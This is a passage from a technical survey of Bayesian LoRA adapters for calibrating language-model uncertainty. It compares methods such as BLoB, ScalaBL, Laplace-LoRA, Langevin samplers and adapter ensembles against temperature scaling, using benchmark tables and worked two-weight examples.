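where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length 1, as are those of $V$. Mathematicians call the set of all such matrices of a given size a Stiefel manifold. For a matrix with 4096 rows and 16 columns, these conditions remove only 136 of the 65,536 dimensions, so this is a structured posterior but not a small one.

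Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to $U$ would move it off the manifold, so the method fits a Laplace approximation in the tangent space, which contains the directions in which $U$ can move while staying on the manifold to first order. It adds the noise there and then makes the columns of $U$ perpendicular unit vectors again. For example, if $U$ is the single vector (1, 0), tangent noise might move it to (1, 0.5), and rescaling to unit length gives (0.89, 0.45).

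Shihab and colleagues tested which part of the adapter needs to be random. They used LLaMA2-7B on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was about 89% in every case:

| Random part | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Strengths $\sigma$ only | 4.3 |
| $U$ only | 3.1 |
| $U$ and $V$ | 2.8 |
| All | 2.7 |

On these figures, uncertainty about directions matters much more than uncertainty about strengths. Yet ScalaBL, which makes only the strengths random, lowered its average ECE by 61%, compared with 17% here. The datasets differ, and Shihab and colleagues add the noise after fitting the weights, while ScalaBL trains with it. ScalaBL's improvement may therefore come more from training with noise than from the final posterior, as seemed to be the case for other variational methods.

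Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit remains without a posterior at prediction time. Shihab and colleagues trained a single deterministic adapter to imitate the averaged predictions, and its ECE was 3.2.

The full method had an ECE of 2.7 on MNLI, compared with 3.9 for Laplace-LoRA and 3.0 for an ensemble of five adapters. Its ECE improved slightly as rank increased, from 3.3 at rank 4 to 2.6 at rank 64.

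These results are hard to rely on without replication, partly because the paper's parameter count doesn't match the setup it describes. The paper lists 1.05 million adapter parameters at rank 16, but adapting four matrices in each of the model's 32 layers would take about 16.8 million.

Shihab and colleagues also report a puzzling effect of the prior. Raising its precision from 0.1 to 1 lowered the ECE from 4.1 to 2.7. At the recommended setting, the prior adds a precision of at most about 1 in each tangent direction. In 4096 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 64, while each column of $U$ has a length of 1. The samples can therefore stay near the fitted weights only if the data supply a precision in the thousands in almost every direction, and the change in the prior should then hardly matter.

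*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) uses a similar factorisation but represents the posterior by a set of adapters instead of fitting a Gaussian. Its algorithm, Stein variational gradient descent, moves the adapters towards probable settings while pushing them apart.

### Adapters on quantised models

People often quantise a model before fine-tuning it, storing the frozen weights with fewer bits to save memory. There appears to be no published controlled test of how this affects an adapter posterior. Such a test would fit the same posterior on full-precision and quantised copies of one base model. Related work mostly addresses other questions. For example, *BayesQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) uses a posterior over the weights to decide how to quantise them.

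The closest evidence comes from two sets of experiments with BLoB on LLaMA2-7B. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* reports that Wang and colleagues used 8-bit frozen weights, and it reran the method with 16-bit weights. Averaged over the six datasets, the 16-bit version had 77.4% accuracy, an ECE of 5.0 and an NLL of 0.52, almost the same as the 8-bit version. Results on individual datasets varied more, and the experiments differed in more than precision, but they show no sign of a large effect at 8 bits. Many users quantise to 4 bits, where rounding errors are much larger.

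The two-weight model shows why familiar test data might not reveal the problem. Suppose quantisation raises the frozen weight $w_2$ by 0.5, and training then lowers $w_1$ by 0.45 to compensate. The prediction changes by only 0.05 at the familiar input (1, 1), but by 0.95 at (1, −1). The posterior variance of $w_1$ remains 0.5 because the adapter posterior treats the rounded weight as exact.

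## How close is an adapter posterior to the posterior it stands in for?

An adapter method introduces two errors relative to the posterior over all the weights. Treating the pretrained weights as known causes a restriction error, and then replacing the adapter posterior with a Gaussian or a few samples causes an approximation error. More computation can shrink the approximation error but not the restriction error.

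Good calibration can hide both. In the two-weight example, the variance of a new answer is the variance from the weights plus 10 for noise. At the familiar input (1, 1), the total is 10.5 with $w_2$ frozen and 10.53 under the full posterior. If the prior is right, a nominal 90% interval from the frozen model still covers 90% of the answers there. At (1, −1), the total is still 10.5 with $w_2$ frozen but 20 under the full posterior, so the same interval covers only 77% of the answers, which a test set of inputs like (1, 1) would not show.

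The two errors can also offset each other, because freezing weights removes variance and Laplace-LoRA's separate blocks can add it. Tuning a temperature or a prior precision can bring the total variance close to the right value on familiar inputs without correcting either error.

### The best subspace of a given size

Faller and Martin measured the restriction error directly, in networks small enough for a full Laplace approximation. They compared predictions instead of weights. Let each row of $J$ be the gradient of the network's output at one input, and let $H$ be the precision matrix of the full posterior. The predictions then have covariance $S = JH^{-1}J^\top$. Confining the weights to $s$ directions, the columns of $P$, changes this to

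$$S_P = J P\,(P^\top H P)^{-1} P^\top J^\top.$$

The best subspace minimizes the Frobenius distance between $S_P$ and $S$, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their corresponding entries.

Since $P$ has $s$ columns, $S_P$ has rank $s$ at most. By a classical theorem (Eckart–Young–Mirsky), the closest matrix of that rank to $S$ keeps its $s$ largest eigenvalues, $\Lambda_s$, with their eigenvectors $U_s$, and drops the rest. No subspace can do better, and one subspace does exactly this well:

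$$P^* = H^{-1}J^\top U_s.$$

To check, substitute it: $JP^* = SU_s = U_s\Lambda_s$ and $P^{*\top}HP^* = \Lambda_s$, so $S_{P^*} = U_s\Lambda_s U_s^\top$.

For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the two-weight example, $S$ is diagonal with entries 0.53 and 10. The best single direction is (1, −1), which keeps the entry of 10 and drops the entry of 0.53, so the distance is 0.53. Freezing $w_2$ instead gives a distance of about 9.5.

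The factor $H^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions that the training data constrain weakly. Ordinary training has no such factor, because its gradients are combinations of the rows of $J$ for the training inputs. In the example, every training gradient points along (1, 1), which accounts for almost none of the uncertainty. LoRA learns its directions from gradients like these. Its tens of thousands of directions per weight matrix may be enough to include the weakly constrained ones, but Faller and Martin did not test adapters.

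### How many dimensions were enough

Faller and Martin scored each subspace by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and those of the full Laplace approximation. They tested four regression models with about 18,000 weights each and an image classifier with 12,458. They report that the best subspace can match the full approximation closely when its number of dimensions is less than 1% of the number of weights, or at most 125 to 187 dimensions depending on the network.

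That subspace is only a benchmark, because computing it requires the full covariance and the test inputs. The practical version uses a Kronecker-factored covariance and a sample of training inputs (100 images for the classifiers). This version was usually closer to the full approximation than any method that selects individual weights. The exception was a regression network in which 93% of the weights had gradients near zero, so selecting the remaining weights worked well.

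For larger networks they had no full covariance to compare with, so they used the trace of $S_P$, the sum of the predictive variances. Restricting the posterior to a subspace can only lower this sum, so a higher trace means that the subspace has kept more of the variance. On the small networks, the trace ranked the subspaces in almost the same order as the divergence did. But we can't calculate what share of the variance a subspace keeps without knowing the full trace. The method also has to store $P$, which takes 1.1 billion numbers for 100 directions in an 11-million-weight classifier and would take 700 billion for the same number of directions in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

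Moving closer to the full approximation didn't always improve calibration. Each larger subspace contains the smaller ones, so its covariance is at least as close to the full covariance. But on clothing images, going from 120 to 1,000 directions raised the ECE from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, going from 10 to 100 raised it from 3.6 to 4.8, worse than the point estimate's 4.0. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the ECE fell from 2.9 to 2.5 with the larger subspace. The full Laplace approximation is inexact and uses a fitted prior, so how closely a subspace matches it doesn't determine how well calibrated the predictions are.

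### Low-rank posteriors against full-rank ones

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) compares low-rank and full-rank posteriors in networks trained from scratch. The low-rank version writes each whole weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and puts independent Gaussians on their entries, while the full-rank version puts an independent Gaussian on every weight. "Singular" here means that the low-rank posterior lies on a set of matrices with zero volume, which differs from Watanabe's use of the term.

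The tasks were predicting deaths in intensive care, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and forecasting air pollution. For each one, the researchers also measured how well the model's uncertainty separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, such as newborns when the training patients were adults:

| Task | Measure | Full-rank | Low-rank | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
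| Intensive care | AUROC for deaths | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.929 |
| | NLL | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| | AUROC, unfamiliar inputs | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 75.2% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| | NLL | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
| | AUROC, unfamiliar inputs | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |
| Air pollution | Mean absolute error | 10.55 | 10.63 | 10.45 |
| | ECE (percentage points) | 11.1 | 11.4 | 31.7 |
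| | AUROC, unfamiliar inputs | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |

The low-rank posterior performed comparably with far fewer parameters (1.5 million against 19.8 million for the film-review network). On the air-pollution data, it was much better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

The full-rank posterior in the table is a poor reference, so this result doesn't show that the restriction is harmless. The full-rank posterior ignores all correlations between weights, and on film reviews it was less accurate than an ordinary network without a posterior (75.2% against 81.2%). Its approximation error probably outweighed any benefit from the extra weights. The low-rank version does have correlations, since weights in the same row or column share factors. The setting also differs from fine-tuning, where a low-rank update is added to a full-rank pretrained matrix.

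Toure and Stephens also prove a bound on the effect of cutting a trained matrix down to rank $r$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the output and inputs have length at most $R$, the expected loss changes by no more than

$$LR\,\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \cdots},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values in decreasing order. With singular values of 3, 2, 0.2 and 0.1, cutting to rank 2 changes the loss by at most $0.22\,LR$. For an adapter, one would apply this to the update that full fine-tuning finds. But the bound concerns one fitted matrix and not the spread around it. A direction can contribute nothing to the fitted weights and still hold most of the uncertainty, as (1, −1) does in the two-weight example.

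None of the adapter studies discussed so far compares Bayesian LoRA with Bayesian fine-tuning of all the weights on a language model, or checks an adapter posterior against a long, accurate sampling run like those Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provides for small networks. A fair comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning would need matching priors. The formulas of Kuśmierczyk and colleagues suggest how to get them, since a LoRA prior gives about the same predictive variance as independent noise of variance $r\sigma^4$ on every weight. One could then compare the two posteriors' predictions question by question, rather than through an average such as ECE.

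### Sampling adapters with Langevin dynamics

The approximation error is easier to study, because a sampler for an adapter has only a few million parameters to explore. Let $V(\theta)$ be the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior. Langevin Monte Carlo takes a gradient step downhill and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\,\nabla V(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2h}\;\varepsilon_k.$$

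Suppose there is one weight and $V$ has curvature 100, so the posterior variance is 0.01. With a step size $h$ of 0.001, each gradient step multiplies the weight by 0.9 and its variance by 0.81, and the noise then adds 0.002 to the variance. The variance settles at $0.002/0.19 \approx 0.0105$. With a step size ten times smaller, it settles at 0.01005. The settled variance approaches the posterior variance as the steps shrink, whereas the fluctuations SWAG records shrink with the learning rate.

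For a large model, the gradient must be estimated from a few examples at a time, and occasional huge errors can disrupt the sampler. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found signs of such errors when fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, and the errors grew with distance from the final adapter. Their remedy uses four examples per step. It takes the geometric median of three gradients (the point with the smallest total distance to them), then adds the difference between the fourth gradient and this median, shortened if it is too long.

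They tested this sampler, RA-LMC, on the OpenBookQA science questions with Qwen3-4B and on yes-or-no questions about medical images (the SLAKE dataset) with Qwen3-VL-4B. SG-LMC is the version with ordinary gradients. ECE is in percentage points:

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA NLL | OpenBookQA ECE | SLAKE accuracy | SLAKE NLL | SLAKE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 91.4% | 0.617 | 7.0 | 89.2% | 1.070 | 10.3 |
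| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 3.1 | 89.2% | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 91.6% | 0.459 | 5.8 | 90.0% | 0.660 | 8.4 |
| Laplace | 91.9% | 0.317 | 9.3 | 89.4% | 0.283 | 6.6 |
| TFB | 91.1% | 0.441 | 4.9 | 89.2% | 0.701 | 9.0 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.299 | 2.8 | 88.9% | 0.242 | 2.1 |
| ScalaBL | 90.9% | 0.285 | 3.5 | 89.2% | 0.254 | 3.5 |
| SG-LMC | 86.7% | 0.370 | 4.5 | 89.9% | 0.289 | 5.9 |
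| RA-LMC | 92.1% | 0.264 | 3.0 | 90.6% | 0.254 | 5.1 |

RA-LMC had the best NLL on OpenBookQA and the highest accuracy on both datasets, but BLoB was better calibrated on both. The test sets have only 500 and 355 questions, so most of the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. On OpenBookQA, ScalaBL and temperature scaling differ by just 0.008 in NLL, even though temperature scaling doesn't represent epistemic uncertainty. Similar scores therefore can't show that two methods have similar posteriors.

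### Why the sampler is not a gold standard

The version of RA-LMC that Sahin and colleagues ran on language models doesn't draw accurate samples from the adapter posterior, so it can't be used to measure the approximation error of the other methods in the table.

Their theorem covers Langevin steps whose size depends on the local gradient and noise level. These quantities are hard to determine for a large model, so the practical version uses AdamW updates and adds noise afterwards. AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight, but the noise isn't rescaled to match, so the samples wouldn't follow the posterior even if the noise had the right overall size.

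The noise is also very small. Sahin and colleagues chose its scale on validation data and multiplied the $\sqrt{2h}$ term by 0.000003 for OpenBookQA. The learning rate rises to 0.0001 and falls back to zero over 5,000 steps, so the total noise over a run has a standard deviation of about 0.000002 per weight. A single AdamW step at the peak learning rate can move a weight about 50 times as far. On SLAKE the noise scale was 100 times larger, but the total is still only about the size of two such steps.

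The experiments had no explicit prior either, because adding a Gaussian one made no meaningful difference to performance. Without a prior, the LoRA factors have no proper posterior to sample from. The pairs $(b, a)$ with a given product form an infinitely long curve along which the likelihood is constant, so the total probability is infinite, whereas the theorem assumes it is finite.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a bound on the relative Fisher information, which compares the slopes of the sampler's log density with those of the target. Sahin and colleagues note that this measure can be small even when the sampler gives separate peaks the wrong share of the probability. Suppose the posterior has two well-separated peaks with half the probability each, but the sampler spends 90% of its time in one of them. The slopes still match almost everywhere, so the relative Fisher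 information is small. If adapters in that peak give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and those in the other give it 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.82 instead of 0.5.

Each result averages the predictions of ten adapters, each taken from the end of an independent run. With so little injected noise, the adapters must differ mainly because of their random starting points and the order of the examples, so in practice RA-LMC is close to an ensemble of ten adapters trained with an unusual gradient estimate. It did much better than the ordinary ensemble in the table. The most likely reason is the gradient estimate, which limits the influence of unusual examples and may reduce overfitting. Training with the same estimate but no noise would test this.

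Computing a trustworthy reference posterior may be feasible for the smallest adapters. ScalaBL treats only 456 numbers as random in a 7-billion-parameter model. With its projections fixed and a few hundred training examples, one could compute exact gradients and run several long MCMC chains from different starting points. This would measure the approximation error for that posterior, but not the restriction error.

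### What an ensemble of adapters samples

An ensemble averages the predictions of several adapters trained separately on the same data. It can include quite different solutions, which a Gaussian around one adapter can't, but each adapter is a point estimate, so the ensemble has no spread around each solution. It also weights every adapter equally, regardless of how much posterior probability lies nearby.

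Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, give this a variational interpretation. They approximate the posterior by a sum of sharp peaks, one per member, under a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights. The objective then reduces to ordinary training of each member with the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert BA \rVert^2.$$

This penalizes the update itself, so the penalty is the same for all factor pairs with the same product, such as (2, 3) and (1, 6). But the width of the peaks is fixed in advance, and the objective does not ensure that the members differ by the right amount.

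How much the ensemble members differ depends on where they start and how they are trained. In the two-weight example, every gradient points along (1, 1). If the members start from draws of the prior and train without a penalty, they converge to the same sum $w_1 + w_2$ but keep their initial differences in $w_1 - w_2$. The variance is then 0 at (1, 1) and 10 at (1, −1), close to the full posterior's 0.53 and 10. With a penalty, there is only one best setting, so all the members converge to it and the variance is zero everywhere.

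LoRA members start out less diverse than this. $B$ starts at zero, so their initial predictions are identical and only $A$ differs. The first training step changes only $B$, so at rank 8 each member initially responds to its own random set of eight input directions in each layer.

Members of an adapter ensemble still diverge during training. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested ensembles of five rank-8 adapters on LLaMA-13b. In some ensembles, only the adapters' starting points differed, and in others, only the order of training examples. Either source of randomness was enough for the ensemble to help, but the order of examples contributed more, whereas random starting points usually matter most for networks trained from scratch.

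Ensembles of adapters are practical to store because each adapter takes only 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model. On six multiple-choice datasets, the ensembles usually improved both accuracy and calibration, and they helped much more than dropout at prediction time. Results kept improving up to 20 members, with diminishing returns.

Averaging did not prevent severe overconfidence on the smallest datasets. With 411 training questions on science and mathematics from the MMLU benchmark, the ensemble had an accuracy of 41%, an ECE of 40 points and an NLL of 4.04, compared with 1.39 for guessing. If even one of the five members gives the right answer a probability of 50%, the averaged probability is at least 10%, and the ensemble's NLL on that question is at most 2.3. An average NLL of 4.04 therefore suggests that all five members were often confidently wrong together. Very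 strong weight decay on $B$ prevented the rise in NLL, and combining it with an ensemble gave the best NLL. Other ways of regularizing the adapters, such as stopping very early, could make the members so similar that averaging no longer helped.

Balabanov and Linander found a similar dependence on the data with Mistral-7b. An ensemble of five adapters clearly reduced overfitting on CommonsenseQA, which has thousands of training questions. On two MMLU subsets with only a few hundred training questions each, the ensemble was not significantly better than a single adapter.

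Balabanov and Linander also tracked epistemic uncertainty during training. On CommonsenseQA, validation loss was lowest after three passes through the data. With further training, the ensemble members became more confident in different answers, so their disagreement grew. The posterior doesn't depend on training length, so the size of this disagreement can't be taken as a measure of posterior uncertainty. Ranking inputs by disagreement could be misleading too. After training on the MMLU science and mathematics questions, the ensemble was more uncertain about held-out questions of that kind than about the other two datasets, giving an AUROC below 0.5. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the subject being difficult for the model.

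In the newer Qwen3 tests by Sahin and colleagues, an ordinary ensemble achieved about half of temperature scaling's improvement in NLL on both datasets.

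## Are the reported probabilities calibrated on familiar data?

In many of the comparisons so far, temperature scaling worked about as well as an adapter posterior. But those comparisons often combined results from papers that used different training settings. Samplawski and colleagues built Bayesian Adaptation Gym to run the main methods in the same way on newer models. Their results on familiar data confirm that temperature scaling is competitive. A posterior helps most when the model still has a lot to learn about the task and labelled examples are scarce, and even then its advantage depends on which score is used.

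### One setup for every method

The benchmark compares nine methods: ordinary fine-tuning with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, dropout at prediction time, ensembles of ten adapters, Laplace-LoRA, TFB, BLoB and ScalaBL. It tests them on five Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and, for questions about images, three Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion. Every adapter has rank 8 and changes the query and value matrices and the output layer. The sampling methods average ten predictions, and each result is the mean of four training runs with different random seeds.

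Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, so a poor score may mean only that those settings don't suit Qwen3. They also repeated some tests at other ranks and with a Gemma3 model, and found the same general pattern.

All adapters trained for 5,000 steps with four examples per step, regardless of dataset size. That is about two passes through a training set of 10,000 examples but 125 passes through a set of 160, so the adapters with the least data also had the most opportunity to overfit.

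### Tests that leave little to learn

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tested Bayesian adapters on the multiple-choice datasets that Yang and colleagues used for Laplace-LoRA. Samplawski and colleagues object that modern models can already answer most of these questions before fine-tuning. They call the gap between accuracy before and after fine-tuning "headroom". These are results for the 8-billion-parameter models:

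| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| SLAKE (medical images) | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Circuit Logic | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| Symbolic regression | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

An appendix table lists the fine-tuned accuracy on ARC-Challenge as 91.2%, which would mean fine-tuning brought no improvement. If fine-tuning hardly changes which questions the model gets right, a Bayesian method can do little more than adjust the model's confidence in what it learned during pretraining. Samplawski and colleagues describe this as "a very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process".

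Two of the new tasks leave the model much more to learn. In Circuit Logic, the model works out whether a Boolean circuit drawn in text characters outputs true or false. In symbolic regression, it picks which of four formulas produced a plot. The pretrained model did worse than guessing on Circuit Logic, so part of the gain there may come from learning to read the drawings.

On symbolic regression with 10,000 training examples, BLoB and ScalaBL had higher NLLs (0.102 and 0.141) than ordinary fine-tuning (0.092). Ordinary fine-tuning already had an ECE of 1.6 percentage points. The point estimate had learned the task without becoming overconfident, so there was almost nothing for a posterior to correct.

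On MathVerse, fine-tuning barely improved accuracy and made the probabilities far worse. Temperature scaling lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) to 1.14 and ScalaBL lowered it to 1.07, but much of each improvement came from reversing the damage from fine-tuning.

### One fitted number as a rival

The next table compares methods on three of the smaller datasets, again with the 8-billion-parameter models. ECE is in percentage points here and in the rest of the section.

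| Method | ARC-Challenge ECE | ARC-Challenge NLL | OpenBookQA ECE | OpenBookQA NLL | SLAKE ECE | SLAKE NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 7.9 | 0.833 | 5.6 | 0.350 | 10.0 | 0.980 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 0.277 | 3.3 | 0.221 | 3.2 | 0.270 |
| Ensemble | 6.5 | 0.640 | 5.7 | 0.285 | 8.2 | 0.716 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9 | 0.853 | 7.1 | 0.245 | 10.9 | 0.320 |
| TFB | 6.5 | 0.578 | 4.1 | 0.268 | 8.1 | 0.582 |
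| BLoB | 3.0 | 0.258 | 3.3 | 0.217 | 4.9 | 0.276 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 | 0.264 | 2.6 | 0.210 | 3.7 | 0.265 |

Temperature scaling, BLoB and ScalaBL are almost equally well calibrated, while ensembles and TFB leave much of the overconfidence. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling and BLoB stay close across model sizes. For the smallest model, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 20.9 to 5.6, and BLoB reached 5.2. For the largest, the point estimate's ECE was 4.6, temperature scaling reached 3.1, and BLoB reached 2.5.

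TFB's stopping rule probably explains its weak results. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no training question leads by a large logit margin $m$, so that its NLL is about $e^{-m}$. Gaussian noise with variance $v$ in the margin raises the average NLL to about $e^{-m + v/2}$. TFB allows a rise of 0.3%, which gives $v \approx 0.006$ for any large $m$. The search therefore allows the same tiny amount of noise on the training questions whether the adapter is somewhat or extremely overconfident. This can correct the overconfidence only if the noise has a much larger effect on new questions.

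Laplace-LoRA failed in the opposite direction on ARC-Challenge, where it was severely underconfident, as in the earlier tests on Mistral and Llama models.

Temperature scaling also takes less computation at prediction time, since it runs the network once, whereas the sampling methods in the benchmark run it ten times. None of the sampling methods was significantly faster than the others. Most need no more memory than a point estimate because they run the samples one after another, but Laplace-LoRA needs more. Lin and colleagues timed several methods on the medium Winogrande set and found that BLoB, with four samples, took 6.3 times as long as standard LoRA to make predictions. Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long, or 1.9 times when only the output layer's adapter was random. Training time matters less, since most runs in the benchmark took between 5 and 20 minutes.

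Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier will probably find it easier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

### Small training sets

Winogrande provides the clearest test of the effect of scarce data, because its training sets are nested and share one test set. The table shows NLL for the 8-billion-parameter model. For reference, the last row shows the NLL from giving every chosen answer the same confidence, equal to the point estimate's test accuracy.

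| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

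Compared with an uncorrected point estimate, Bayesian adaptation is most useful with little training data, as Samplawski and colleagues conclude from the similar performance of all the methods on the largest set. Compared with temperature scaling, BLoB has a worse NLL with 160 and 640 examples and a clearly better one only with 2,558. Its ECE is lower at every size, but by just 0.6 points with 160 examples (12.6 against 13.2).

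With 640 examples or fewer, every method did worse than the constant confidence in the last row, because each gave too much confidence to some wrong answers or too little to some right ones. An adapter posterior should be able to beat a constant, which is the same for easy and hard questions. BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA beat it with 2,558 examples, and temperature scaling beat it only with 10,234.

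Some of the point estimate's improvement with more data may come from making fewer passes over the data. Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments support this, since stopping after five passes removed most of the point estimate's excess NLL on 640 sentences. A benchmark with the number of training steps tuned separately for each training set would show how much of the Bayesian advantage remains.

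Variational training can also prevent a small model from learning. Trained on 2,558 sentences, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 62.3% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning but 50.2% with ScalaBL, which is no better than guessing. Its ECE with ScalaBL was nevertheless only 3.5.

### When the held-out data are few or different

Temperature scaling requires labelled examples that the adapter hasn't trained on. In the Winogrande test, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 held-out sentences, 188 times as many as the 160 in the smallest training set. A user with only 160 labelled sentences for training would not have 30,000 more for fitting the temperature.

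A few hundred held-out examples seem to be enough for temperature scaling. The validation sets had 299 questions for ARC-Challenge and 355 for SLAKE. MMStar, a set of image questions, had 225, and temperature scaling still lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 31.6 to 8.5. ScalaBL reached an ECE of 12.5, with almost the same NLL as temperature scaling.

Fitting a temperature to a few dozen examples can fail completely. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 25% chance ($0.9^{13}$) of answering all 13 questions in a validation set correctly. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the temperature approaches zero, so the best fit is total certainty about every answer. With 100 questions, the chance of a perfect score is about 0.003%. This is a practical concern, as Kuśmierczyk and colleagues showed in experiments with 13 validation examples, where a well-chosen prior gave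 much better probabilities than a fitted temperature.

A method that needs no validation set can also train on the labels that temperature scaling would hold out. BLoB, trained on all 640 Winogrande sentences, had an accuracy of 77.1% and an NLL of 0.61. An ordinary adapter trained on 160 of them, with the rest held out, had an accuracy of 71.7% and an NLL of 0.64 after temperature scaling. Few people would hold out three-quarters of their data, so the difference in practice is smaller.

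Even a large validation set doesn't help if it differs from the test data. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling gave an NLL between 0.70 and 0.75 with all four training sets. A very high temperature makes every prediction nearly 50%, which guarantees an NLL of about 0.69. With 30,164 validation sentences, chance is unlikely to explain why the fitted temperatures did worse than that. After training on 10,234 sentences, scaling raised this model's NLL from 0.700 to 0.750, so the fitted temperature must have made the model more confident.

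The most likely explanation is that the validation sentences were easier than the test sentences. Samplawski and colleagues took the validation sentences from the largest Winogrande training set, while the test sentences form a separate set. If this explanation is right, temperature scaling would have done better here with a more representative validation set, though users can't always get one.

### What a temperature cannot change

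Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which answer gets the highest probability. On yes-or-no questions, it also doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so someone who sends the least confident tenth of the answers to a human reviewer will send the same ones either way.

Averaging predictions over a posterior can change both the reported probability and the answer. Suppose the point estimate gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, but three sampled adapters give it 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.47, so the answer becomes "no".

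On familiar data, this flexibility has produced little benefit so far. TFB is a good test because it keeps the trained adapter and only adds noise around it. On the four Winogrande training sets, its accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the point estimate's. BLoB was about 2 points more accurate than the point estimate with 160 training examples, but it also learns different average weights, so the gain may not come from sampling.

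A temperature can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty either. Lowering a confidence from 0.99 to 0.91 on a yes-or-no question adds 0.36 bits of entropy, all of which the standard split counts as aleatoric. But the confidence needed lowering because 640 examples had not determined the adapter, and that uncertainty is epistemic. ECE and NLL depend only on the final probabilities, so they can't measure whether a method separates the two, but the benchmark's tests with noisy images and active learning can.

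Temperature scaling can also be applied to a posterior's averaged predictions. The benchmark scales only the point estimate, so the temperature-scaled adapter uses validation data that BLoB and ScalaBL don't. Fitting a temperature for those two methods as well would make the comparison fairer.

### Does calibration carry over to generated text?

For a multiple-choice question, one probability describes the whole answer. Generated text has a probability for every token (a word or part of a word), and even if calibrated, these don't directly give the probability that the answer is right. If a model writes a 100-token solution and gives each token a probability of 0.99, the probability of that exact text is 0.37. The chance that the solution is correct could be higher, because other wordings would also be correct, or lower, because a fluent solution can contain a wrong step.

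Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to test token probabilities. Bayesian-LoRA lowered the test NLL from 1.75 to 1.66 and the ECE from 1.48 to 1.41. The point estimate was already well calibrated, so ECE had little room to improve. On the 5% of tokens where the point estimate was most uncertain, ECE fell from 1.60 to 1.26.

They also fine-tuned two models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and scored the probabilities of the written reasoning. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, is from 2024, and the larger, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is from 2025:

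| Method | 14B accuracy | 14B ECE | 14B NLL | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 49.8% | 12.2 | 2.17 | 61.8% | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9% | 10.7 | 1.96 | 61.7% | 8.9 | 1.02 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 49.8% | 7.1 | 0.81 | 61.8% | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| BLoB | 47.2% | 8.4 | 1.21 | 60.4% | 7.2 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 5.8 | 0.51 | 61.9% | 6.3 | 0.72 |

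Here the Bayesian methods clearly beat temperature scaling, unlike in the multiple-choice tests. But the temperature baseline may be weak. On WikiText-2, scaling raised the NLL from 1.76 to 1.78 even on the validation set. Fitting the temperature to that set by maximum likelihood could not have raised the NLL, because a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. The MATH result needs repeating with a carefully fitted temperature. It also concerns the reasoning text, and better probabilities there don't guarantee that the model is less confident in its wrong final answers.

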